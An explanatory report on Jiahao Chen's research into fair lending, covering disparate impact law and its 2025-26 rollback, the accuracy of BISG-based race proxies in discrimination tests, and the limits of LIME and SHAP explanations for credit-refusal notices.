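# Jiahao Chen on AI risk management, auditing and fairness in financial services

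## Who is Jiahao Chen, and why is discrimination in lending hard to test?

Jiahao Chen is a computational scientist who studies the risks of letting machine-learning models make decisions about people, especially decisions about credit. Chen's papers on the subject, most written with colleagues, cover how a bank can measure racial disparities in its lending decisions when it does not know its customers' race, and how it can explain and check its models. In the best-known paper, published in 2019, Chen and four co-authors showed that a common way of measuring such disparities can be systematically wrong. Since leaving banking in 2021, Chen has audited AI systems and worked for New York City. Several other scientists publish under the same name, so a paper by "Jiahao Chen" may be someone else's.

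### From Julia to credit models

Chen trained as a chemist. Chen's profile on the professional network Peerlist lists a 2009 doctorate in chemical physics from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a post as research scientist at MIT from October 2013 to February 2017. The MIT work centred on Julia, a programming language for scientific computing. According to a biography published by the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2023), Chen co-founded and led MIT's Julia Lab, organised the Julia conference from 2014 to 2016 and wrote more than 120 Julia packages.

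In March 2017 Chen moved to Capital One, a large credit card issuer, to run research on machine learning for credit and retail operations. Deep learning was advancing fast, with much of the progress coming from companies. According to SCAI, it felt like "a bait and switch" when the first models Chen put into production at the bank instead used logistic regression and naive Bayes, decades-old statistical methods Chen had been teaching at MIT.

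Both methods are easy to take apart. Logistic regression adds up an applicant's characteristics, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and turns the total into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p might be the chance that a borrower defaults, x₁ the borrower's income and x₂ the number of missed payments. The weights b₁ and b₂ show whether each fact raises or lowers the score, and by how much. Naive Bayes compares how common each fact is among past borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid, then multiplies the ratios as if the facts were independent. A neural network may predict better, but its thousands or millions of weights do not correspond to anything a loan officer could name.

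Chen says the old methods persist because banking rules require models whose behaviour people can understand and which the bank has shown not to discriminate. This simplifies the law a little. No US statute bans neural networks from credit decisions, and no agency certifies a model as free of discrimination before a lender may use it. But lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, supervisors expect banks to test their models, and a lender that discriminates is liable even when software made the decision. Simple models make these demands easier to meet, so the rules encourage them indirectly.

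Because of the episode, Chen began to research fairness and explanation, and whether newer techniques could meet the same legal demands. Chen started a responsible machine learning group at Capital One, then joined JPMorgan Chase in March 2019 as a director of AI research. The work there included new techniques for fair lending reviews and for managing the risks of machine-learning models. By the time Chen left in October 2021, the department had grown to almost 70 full-time PhDs, and Chen was part of its leadership.

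### What the fair lending laws forbid

Two federal statutes are the main protections against credit discrimination in the United States. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in housing, including home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits it in every kind of credit, from mortgages to store cards. Since 2011, a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has written most of the detailed rules under ECOA, known as Regulation B.

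A protected class is a trait that these laws forbid lenders to discriminate on. ECOA originally covered only sex and marital status. Congress expanded it in 1976, and the list reprinted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now includes race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights. The Fair Housing Act's list leaves out age and marital status, and adds disability and familial status, which mainly means having children at home.

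Discrimination can take two legal forms. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected class. A loan officer commits disparate treatment by overlooking a missing pay slip for white applicants but turning Black applicants away for the same gap. So does a lender that picks a neutral-looking criterion, such as a list of postcodes, to keep a group out.

Disparate impact is the harm that a protected class suffers from a policy that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a bank might require a minimum income from everyone who applies for an overdraft line of credit. Women earn less on average, so the bank would refuse them more often than men. Under the test in Regulation B's commentary until 2026, such a policy was lawful if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal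 means. The bank could therefore keep its rule if income predicted repayment and no less unequal measure predicted it as well.

A disparate impact case therefore starts with the demographic disparity, the difference between the rates at which two groups get a favourable outcome. For sex, age or race, this is trivial to calculate as long as each person's group has been recorded.

Discrimination is hard to test for in most consumer credit because nobody has data on applicants' race or sex. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, on the reasoning that a lender cannot act on what it does not know. A narrow exception allows lenders to ask in order to test their own compliance. Mortgage lenders, however, must request race, ethnicity and sex and report them to the government, because Congress decided in 1989 that the public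 should be able to see who gets home loans. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record its own impression based on their appearance or surname.

A card issuer or car lender is answerable for discriminating by a trait that it has never recorded. A model can sort people by race without being given their race, because where people live, where they shop and how long they have had a bank account all vary with race in the United States. To find out whether that has happened, the lender or its regulator has to estimate race from other data. The usual tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places to give each person a probability of belonging to each racial group.

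### The Ally case

BISG was little known until the CFPB used it against car lenders. Many American car buyers borrow through the dealer. A lender quotes the dealer an interest rate based on the buyer's credit risk, the dealer may add a markup, and the two share the extra income. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that Ally, one of the largest car lenders, had let dealers charge higher markups to Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers than to comparable white borrowers. Ally settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to pay $80 million to about 235,000 borrowers and an $18 million penalty.

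Neither Ally nor its dealers had recorded anyone's race. The agencies estimated it with BISG, and the same estimates then had to be used to decide which customers should receive money. There was a reasonable case for using a proxy. The markup was added to a rate that already reflected the borrower's credit risk, so risk was a poor explanation for the gap, and nobody could have examined the practice without some kind of proxy.

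Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee put the phrase "junk science" in the title of a 2015 report on the CFPB's car-lending cases. They alleged that BISG put too many people in the wrong group and overstated the disparities, and that the CFPB knew of this weakness while it was extracting settlements. In 2018 Congress struck down the CFPB's 2013 guidance on lending through car dealers but left ECOA unchanged.

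The critics conflated a statistical complaint with a legal one. They argued that BISG overstates disparities, which is a factual question, and the 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues largely settled when it does. They also objected to holding lenders responsible for disparities they did not intend. That is a legal and political question that no estimator can resolve, and the critics have since had considerable success on it.

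### Disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies are to give low priority to enforcing every law and regulation that includes such liability, and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that rest on it. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so lenders' duties did not change, but federal agencies became less likely to enforce them. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission joined the CFPB and other agencies in declining to enforce disparate impact liability, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

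The CFPB went further and changed Regulation B. The final rule, published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21, deletes the 1977 passage on disparate impact, which used the name "effects test", and replaces it with a statement that ECOA contains no such test. A lender using a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it designed or applied the criterion as a stand-in for a protected class, intending to help or hurt people on that ground. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted the credit programmes that for-profit lenders may set up for disadvantaged groups. It received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

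The legal argument depends on the wording of the statutes. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and the Court took that phrase to refer to consequences. The CFPB finds no such reference in ECOA, which forbids creditors to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race and the other protected traits.

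Opponents can fairly reply that another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also refers only to discriminating, and that the Court held in the same 2015 case that this section reaches disparate impact too. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate impact counted, and that ECOA has no comparable clause. Opponents also point out that a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB does not dispute the quotation, but it gives committee reports little weight beside the text of the statute. Lower court decisions give neither side much support. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, but without much analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those judgments. Two more have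 assumed it without deciding. The CFPB's reading is defensible, but it breaks with almost fifty years of federal practice, and judges owe it no deference. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, leaves open whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

Supporters of the change also make an argument that bears directly on work like Chen's. They say a lender that fears liability for unequal outcomes will start monitoring the racial effects of its policies and adjusting them, and will end up treating people differently by race. The CFPB considers this a constitutional problem, and also a practical one because lenders may shelve new products or models whose effects they can't predict. Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of a lender balancing its outcomes by race. They added that intent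 is very hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision, because a model has no motives. On AI, the CFPB responded that disparate impact liability could burden developers and hold back models that would widen access to credit.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) argued in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, that credit discrimination persists, "sometimes in new and disguised ways", and that mortgage lenders still refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

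Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling binds anyone who makes home loans. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to delete its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to judges, but it cannot repeal a Supreme Court ruling. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. But the 2025 order asks the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides such state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported that mortgage bankers have sued to block New Jersey's new rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

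Mortgage lenders, who record race, still face federal disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. That act does not cover card issuers and car lenders, who mostly do not record race, and the federal regulation that applies to them now recognises only intentional discrimination. They still have reasons to measure gaps between groups, because state authorities can sue them, a court may reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, and a large unexplained gap can serve as evidence that a neutral rule was a deliberate stand-in for race.

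Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using proxy methods such as BISG to check themselves. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance needed would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide how much a statistical imbalance proves by itself.

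## How accurate is a discrimination test when race must be inferred?

Testing for discrimination without race data takes two steps. The tester estimates the probability that each customer belongs to each racial group, usually with BISG, and then uses those probabilities to estimate the gap in outcomes between groups. Better guesses about individuals, which researchers have put a lot of effort into, don't guarantee a good estimate of the gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), which Chen wrote with Geoffry Svacha and three Cornell researchers, Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Madeleine Udell, explains why. Chen had raised the problem in a 2018 position paper, writing that the field had not discussed it.

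### From surname and address to probabilities

BISG starts with the surname. A census table lists what share of the people with each common surname belong to each racial group. BISG then adjusts those shares for where the person lives, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s the surname and g the place. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's whole population that lives in that place. The sum runs over all the groups so that the probabilities add up to one.

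Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood, and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the applicant's probability of being Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%.

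The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are unrelated within each racial group, which is often not the case. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives with the same surname may live near each other. Broad racial categories can also break this assumption. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

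BISG guesses individuals' race fairly well. Its error rate on Florida voters is 15.1%, according to *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival proxy model. But BISG often mistakes members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods for white people. Affluent people are also more likely to get loans, so these errors are correlated with the outcome being tested.

### Two estimators and two small examples

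Call the advantaged group a and the disadvantaged group b, and write μ(u) for the share of group u that the lender approves. The demographic disparity is then

δ = μ(a) − μ(b)

The thresholded estimator sets a cut-off of at least 0.5. It assigns a person to a group if the proxy probability for that group exceeds the cut-off, drops everyone else, and compares approval rates as if the assigned groups were real. Chen and colleagues proposed the weighted estimator as an alternative. It drops nobody, and counts a person with a 70% probability of belonging to group a as 0.7 of a person in group a and 0.3 of a person in group b:

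estimated μ(u) = Σ P(A=u | Zᵢ) × Yᵢ / Σ P(A=u | Zᵢ)

A is the person's true group, Z the proxy information, such as surname and address, and Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. (The paper prints a instead of u inside the probabilities. This must be a slip, because it would give both groups the same approval rate.)

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The high-income one has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the low-income one has the reverse. The tester knows only where people live. With a cut-off of 0.5, the thresholded estimator therefore assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group a and everyone in the low-income one to group b.

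In the first example, the lender approves everybody with a high income and nobody with a low one. It approves 70 of the 100 people in group a and 30 of the 100 in group b, a disparity of 40%. The thresholded estimator compares an all-approved neighbourhood with an all-refused one, so its estimate is 100%. The paper gives no weighted figures for its examples, but they can be calculated from its tables. Group a gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 approvals and group b gets 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, each out of a total weight of 100, so the weighted estimate is 40%, which matches the true disparity exactly.

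In the second example, the lender favours group b in both neighbourhoods, approving 70% of group a and 80% of group b in the high-income area, and 20% and 30% in the low-income area. Group a gets 49 + 6 = 55 approvals and group b gets 24 + 21 = 45. The lender approves 73 people in the high-income area and 27 in the low-income area. The weighted approval rates are therefore 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2% for group a and 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27 = 40.8% for group b.

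| | Approval depends only on income | Group b favoured within each neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True disparity | 70% − 30% = 40% | 55% − 45% = 10% |
| Thresholded estimate | 100% − 0% = 100% | 73% − 27% = 46% |
| Weighted estimate | 70% − 30% = 40% | 59.2% − 40.8% = 18.4% |

### Where the errors come from

The paper's Theorem 3.1 gives the error of the weighted estimator in a very large sample:

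estimated μ(u) − μ(u) → −E[Cov(1(A=u), Y | Z)] / P(A=u)

The term 1(A=u) equals 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. Among people with the same proxy value, here neighbours, its covariance with Y is positive if members of the group are approved more often than the others and negative if less often. The formula averages this covariance over all proxy values, divides by the group's share of the population and reverses the sign.

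The second example confirms it. In each neighbourhood, group a's approval rate is 10 points below group b's, so the covariance for group a is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021. Group a is half the population, so its estimated rate is too high by 0.021 / 0.5, or 4.2 points. Group b's is 4.2 points too low for the same reason. Together, these errors account for the 8.4 points between the estimated 18.4% and the true 10%.

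The weighted estimator is therefore exact if applicants of different races with the same proxy value do equally well, however large the overall disparity. If white applicants do better than their Black neighbours, it understates the disparity. This is an awkward weakness in a discrimination test, because treating neighbours differently by race is what the law most plainly forbids. Including everything the lender's model uses in the proxy would remove the statistical bias, because race could then add nothing to the prediction of the decision. But the tester would need to know how race varies with all those inputs, and census tables don't have nearly enough detail for that.

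Theorem 3.3 covers the thresholded estimator, which can go wrong in more ways. Its approval rate for Black applicants, for example, is actually the rate for all applicants in heavily Black neighbourhoods. The figure is therefore wrong if white people in those neighbourhoods fare differently from their Black neighbours, or if Black people who live elsewhere, whom it leaves out, fare differently from Black people in heavily Black areas. Under segregation, Black people who live elsewhere tend to have higher incomes and get more loans, so leaving them out makes the Black approval rate look too low and the disparity too large. A higher cut-off leaves out more people and increases the effect of these differences between neighbourhoods. Differences within neighbourhoods can bias the estimate in either direction.

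### The test on mortgage data

Mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, so inferred race can be checked against reported race in their records. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012. The public files contain no surnames, so they inferred race from location alone. They used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for census statistics, as the probabilities that the applicant belonged to each group. In one Alabama tract, every applicant was given an 86% probability of being white, 10% of being Black, 2% of being Hispanic and 1% of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

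With cut-offs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the thresholded estimator overstated the disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Its approval rate for white applicants was roughly correct, but its rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low. The weighted estimator understated the same disparities, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the thresholded estimate could be too high or too low, while the weighted one was only slightly too low.

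As the cut-off rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of people left unclassified rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. Chen and colleagues warn against favouring a low cut-off on this basis. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two opposing errors happened to offset each other, and they may not do so for another lender. Nobody can tell which cut-off is best without knowing people's true races.

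The test did not include surnames, so it was not a test of BISG itself, although BISG also relies on location and probably shares much of the problem. The paper also covers only one measure of fairness, the raw gap in approval rates, which takes no account of credit risk. Its theory assumes that the proxy probabilities are correct for the people who apply. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) show in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that this can be far from true. Hispanic people were 45.1% of the Los Angeles area's population but only 17.4% of the 2023 mortgage applicants in the study.

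The paper also does not show that the CFPB overstated the disparities in the Ally case. That case was about interest markups, not approvals, and, as Fisher and colleagues note, the CFPB did not explain in its 2014 report on BISG how it calculated disparities from probabilities.

### Why more data does not settle it

Two of Chen's co-authors soon reached a more pessimistic result. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) treats the problem as joining two datasets. The lender's file links proxies to decisions and the census links proxies to race, but neither links race to decisions. The paper proves that such data generally cannot determine the exact disparity, even with unlimited records, unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome.

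In the second example, the tester knows that the high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group a, 30 from group b and 73 approvals. Group a could have received anywhere from 43 to 70 of those approvals. In the low-income neighbourhood, group a could have received anywhere from 0 to all 27 of the approvals. The overall disparity could therefore be anywhere from −14% to 94%. The first example doesn't have this uncertainty because everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision.

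Kallus and colleagues derived formulas for the narrowest range of disparities that the data allow. They tested the formulas on 14,903 mortgage applications from people earning up to $100,000, using county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true disparity, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed them.

These ranges reflect the uncertainty, but one that includes zero is of little use to a bank or regulator. To get a more useful answer, the tester must add an assumption or collect some real race data.

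### What later methods repair

The weighted estimator is right only if race makes no difference to the outcome once surname and location are known. BIRDiE, a method from McCartan and colleagues, assumes instead that surname makes no difference once race and location are known, so white applicants called Smith and white applicants called Thomas in the same area should do equally well.

This makes surnames a way to recover the missing rates. Take the high-income neighbourhood from the second example and suppose that people with one surname are 90% group a and have an approval rate of 71%, while people with another are 40% group a and have a rate of 76%. If surname itself has no effect, then

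0.9 × μ(a) + 0.1 × μ(b) = 71%

0.4 × μ(a) + 0.6 × μ(b) = 76%

The only solution is 70% for group a and 80% for group b, which are the true rates. Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model to all of them at once.

In a test on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file, the true gap between Black and white voters' rates of registering as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points. The weighted estimator gave 24.1 and BIRDiE gave 48.5. BIRDiE was much more accurate, but the test covered party registration, not lending. BIRDiE fails if the lender reacts to names, which a discrimination test should detect. It can also fail if surnames reflect differences within a racial group, such as country of origin.

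Fisher and colleagues, of the firm Stratyfy, offer a simpler alternative for credit approvals, an ordinary regression of the lender's decisions on the race probabilities. They tested it on 54,248 Los Angeles mortgage applications, where the Black approval rate was 86.9% of the white rate. The typical error in estimating that ratio was 10.6 percentage points with the weighted estimator and 2.2 with the regression. The comparison favors the regression because it also used race probabilities adjusted for applicants' incomes, and because the surnames were synthetic, drawn to satisfy part of the method's key assumption.

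That assumption is stricter than BIRDiE's because it requires that neither surname nor location affect approval except through race. When Fisher and colleagues simulated an area whose residents' approval chances differed by about 30 points for reasons other than race, the regression did worse than the simpler estimators. In the second example, approval rises by 46 points as group a's share of the neighbourhood rises by 40 points, so the regression gives an impossible disparity of 46 / 0.4 = 115%. Fisher and colleagues suggest using surnames alone when location is a problem, though this makes the estimates noisier.

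Analysts can check some assumptions with a sample of customers whose race is known. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2024), proved that the true disparity lies between the weighted and regression estimates if two patterns have the same direction. In lending, white applicants would have to do better than other applicants with the same estimated probability of being white, and within each race, applicants with a higher probability would have to do better than those with a lower one. In the second example, the patterns have opposite directions, and both estimates are too high.

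Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on predictions of voter turnout in six states, knowing the true race of only 1,500 people in each sample of 150,000. Their ranges were 3.8 times narrower on average than those of Kallus and colleagues, and almost always showed which group was ahead. This looks like the most promising approach for a lender. Lenders could collect the race labels under the self-testing exception in Regulation B, although customers who volunteer their race may differ from those who don't.

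Other researchers have tried to improve the proxy. A 2024 model by Argyle and Barber uses more details about the person and the neighbourhood than BISG does. A better proxy can substantially change the measured gap. On small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019, Greenwald and colleagues found an approval gap of 1.4 points using BISG with the weighted estimator, and 2.3 points when they estimated race from images. But images are a proxy too, and the 2019 proof shows that a better proxy narrows the range of possible answers but only a perfect one reduces it to a single answer.

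*ℓBISG* (2026) builds the race probabilities without a table linking surnames to race, using lists of names typical of each group instead. It performs as well as standard BISG, which uses census tables of name frequencies. The method can be applied outside the United States, as a separate study predicting religious sect in Lebanon illustrates. Estimating disparities with it still requires BIRDiE's assumption or a similar one. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) extends the two-dataset approach to separate files that share some variables. Its ranges consistently contained the true value, but the tests used few variables and one measure of fairness.

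Xin and colleagues examined a common kind of audit that assigns each person their most probable race and then runs a regression on those labels. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Black drivers' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white drivers' using reported race, and $3.42 higher using inferred race. After controls for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was $1.74 using reported race and $2.27 using inferred race.

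More than a fifth of the people labelled Black were white, which by itself would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. But the labelling mistakes also varied with the make-up of the neighbourhood, as premiums did, and this widened the gap by more than the first error shrank it. For Hispanic drivers, the inferred gap was slightly too small. The premiums were averages that varied only by place, age and sex, so the data probably exaggerate the role of location. Still, the study shows that an audit can overstate or understate a gap even when most of its labels are right.

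LinkedIn uses BISG probabilities to measure racial disparities in its live AI systems, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). The paper leaves calibrating the probabilities to LinkedIn's own members as future work.

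## How should banks explain and control the models that decide on credit?

Disparity tests compare groups of applicants, but ECOA also gives each refused applicant a right to know why. The lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice, which gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. So a bank has to know why its model refused each person, and its supervisors also expect it to know whether the model works.

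### What an adverse action notice must contain

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of Regulation B, sets out the detailed requirements. The lender must disclose all its principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of a car was a principal reason, the notice must mention it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is specific enough. The CFPB doesn't require a set number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

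*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that it is not enough for a lender to cite internal policy or tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The lender also can't just pass on the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose those separately.

These duties were still in force in late 2026. In May 2025 the CFPB did withdraw a 2022 circular on notices for decisions made with complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the circular, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB had warned lenders that they could not excuse a violation by calling their technology too complicated or opaque to understand. But the circular only interpreted the regulation, which still requires accurate and specific reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant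 Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes in the 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from the regulation, and none of them concerns these notices.

Picking the principal reasons takes some judgement even with a simple scorecard, where each fact about the applicant earns points and the lender approves anyone above a pass mark. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. With invented numbers, the two methods can disagree:

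| | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 55 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 20 and 25, so credit history is the main reason. A lender that used only two factors would list both, but if it used a dozen or more, the choice of method would affect which ones the applicant hears about.

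### Reasons from a complex model

A neural network does not assign separate points to income and credit history. The effect of each input depends on the others. For example, a large debt may matter little if the applicant has a high income but matter a great deal if they don't. Lenders can instead use a feature importance method, which scores how much each input contributed to the model's output.

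LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights in that sum show which facts mattered for people similar to this applicant.

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. It adds the applicant's facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages over every possible order:

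φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the importance of input i, n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs added before i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

On a simple scorecard, the usual version of SHAP gives each factor the applicant's points minus the average points in a comparison group. It therefore matches one of the CFPB's methods if the comparison group is people who just passed, and the other if it is all applicants. When the inputs interact, there are no separate points to compare, and it is unclear what a "substantially similar" result would be.

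### Chen's proposals of 2018

Chen (2018), in *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation*, argued that explanations help banks find mistakes in their data as well as comply with the law. An applicant who reads "recent missed payments" but has never missed one knows that something is wrong. Chen cited a Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports that could lead to worse loan terms.

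These errors and gaps affect some groups more than others. Hispanic Americans, for example, are more likely than white or Black Americans to have no credit history. People without a credit history struggle to get the credit they need to build one, so correcting the records can break this cycle.

Chen also pointed out that the problem extends to marketing. When a card issuer uses credit bureau data to pick customers and sends them an offer, the law treats that offer as a firm offer of credit. The model used to pick those customers is therefore close to a credit approval model.

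The paper, which Chen wrote alone while at Capital One, ends with four hypotheses:

- Different audiences need different explanations. Chen expected experts' and the public's satisfaction with the same explanation to be moderately correlated at best.
- Inputs that can be measured directly, such as salary, explain more than constructed ones, such as a risk band from another model.
- People will be more satisfied with explanations from a simple local approximation, such as LIME, than with explanations taken directly from a complex model.
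- People's satisfaction with an explanation may not match statistical measures of its quality.

They were proposals for research, not findings. Chen ran no experiments for the paper.

### The seven challenges

By 2021 Chen was more cautious. In *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, Chen and Storchan (2021) reviewed the technical literature while working at JPMorgan, when regulators were showing interest in explanation methods. They concluded that no single method would suit every use, and that banks should start from what each audience needs to know.

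Three of the challenges are about purpose and audience. The right method depends on what the explanation is for, the type of data and model, and how people react to the explanation. For instance, "you were refused because your income is too low" gives evidence for a decision, while "you would be approved if you earned $5,000 more" predicts the model's decision on a different application. LIME and SHAP provide only the first kind of explanation, which is all Regulation B requires, but many applicants would find the second more useful.

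Chen and Storchan also cited comparisons in which different methods often disagreed, and said JPMorgan's internal research had found the same. They cited a Microsoft study which found that people tend to trust AI-generated explanations too much, whatever their expertise.

For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) held 13 interviews at three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands. They found that banks and supervisors disagreed about how much needed explaining. One bank kept the details of its mortgage model from the employees who used it, to stop them from gaming it.

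The fourth challenge is the lack of an agreed way to tell whether an explanation is correct. The usual measure is fidelity, or how closely the explanation's simple model reproduces the outputs of the real one. Chen and Storchan objected that this gives too much weight to inputs that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. An explanation could therefore score well on fidelity even if it matches the real model poorly for actual applicants.

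The fifth is fragility. Suppose a model refuses someone mainly because of card debt, with an importance of 0.40, followed by a short credit history at 0.30. The bank then adds a second column with the same debt figure from another credit bureau. In half of the orders that SHAP averages over, the first debt column comes before the second and gets the whole 0.40, and in the other half the second column gets it. Each column therefore averages 0.20, and the short credit history becomes the main reason for the refusal, although neither the applicant nor the decision has changed.

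When two inputs are exact copies, the bank can easily fix the problem by adding their scores back together. But real inputs, such as income, rent and job tenure, more often overlap than match exactly, and the bank has to decide whether to treat them as one reason or three.

SHAP also requires an assumption about the values of inputs it has not yet added. One version infers them from the inputs already known. It can then attribute part of the model's output to an input that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. A notice based on this could break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. Another version fills in values from other applicants. It never attributes anything to an unused input, but it creates impossible applicants, such as someone whose two records of the same debt differ.

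These artificial people make the sixth challenge, manipulation, possible. A dishonest lender could build a model that checks whether an applicant looks real, then scores real applicants partly by postcode and artificial ones only by income. LIME and SHAP would query it largely with artificial applicants, and so attribute its decisions to income. An outsider who can only send queries might miss this, but a colleague with access to the code should find it.

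The seventh challenge is that explanations can reveal a model that the bank wants to keep secret. An outsider who repeatedly queries a method such as SHAP can learn the model's boundary between approval and refusal. Chen and Storchan give a real-world example from their employer, Chase, which generally refuses new cards to people who have opened five or more in the past 24 months. Customers worked out this "5/24" rule by comparing the results of their applications.

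The example is weaker than it looks because customers worked out the rule from the decisions alone, so vaguer explanations would not have protected it. The law also limits what a lender can hide. Under the CFPB interpretation, a lender that automatically refuses people because of a negative factor must disclose that factor but does not have to disclose the cut-off.

The change since 2018 is real but partial. Chen had expected people to find LIME's explanations satisfying but had not claimed that they would be accurate. Both papers could be right, which would be a problem because people are less likely to notice that an explanation misdescribes the model when they find it satisfying.

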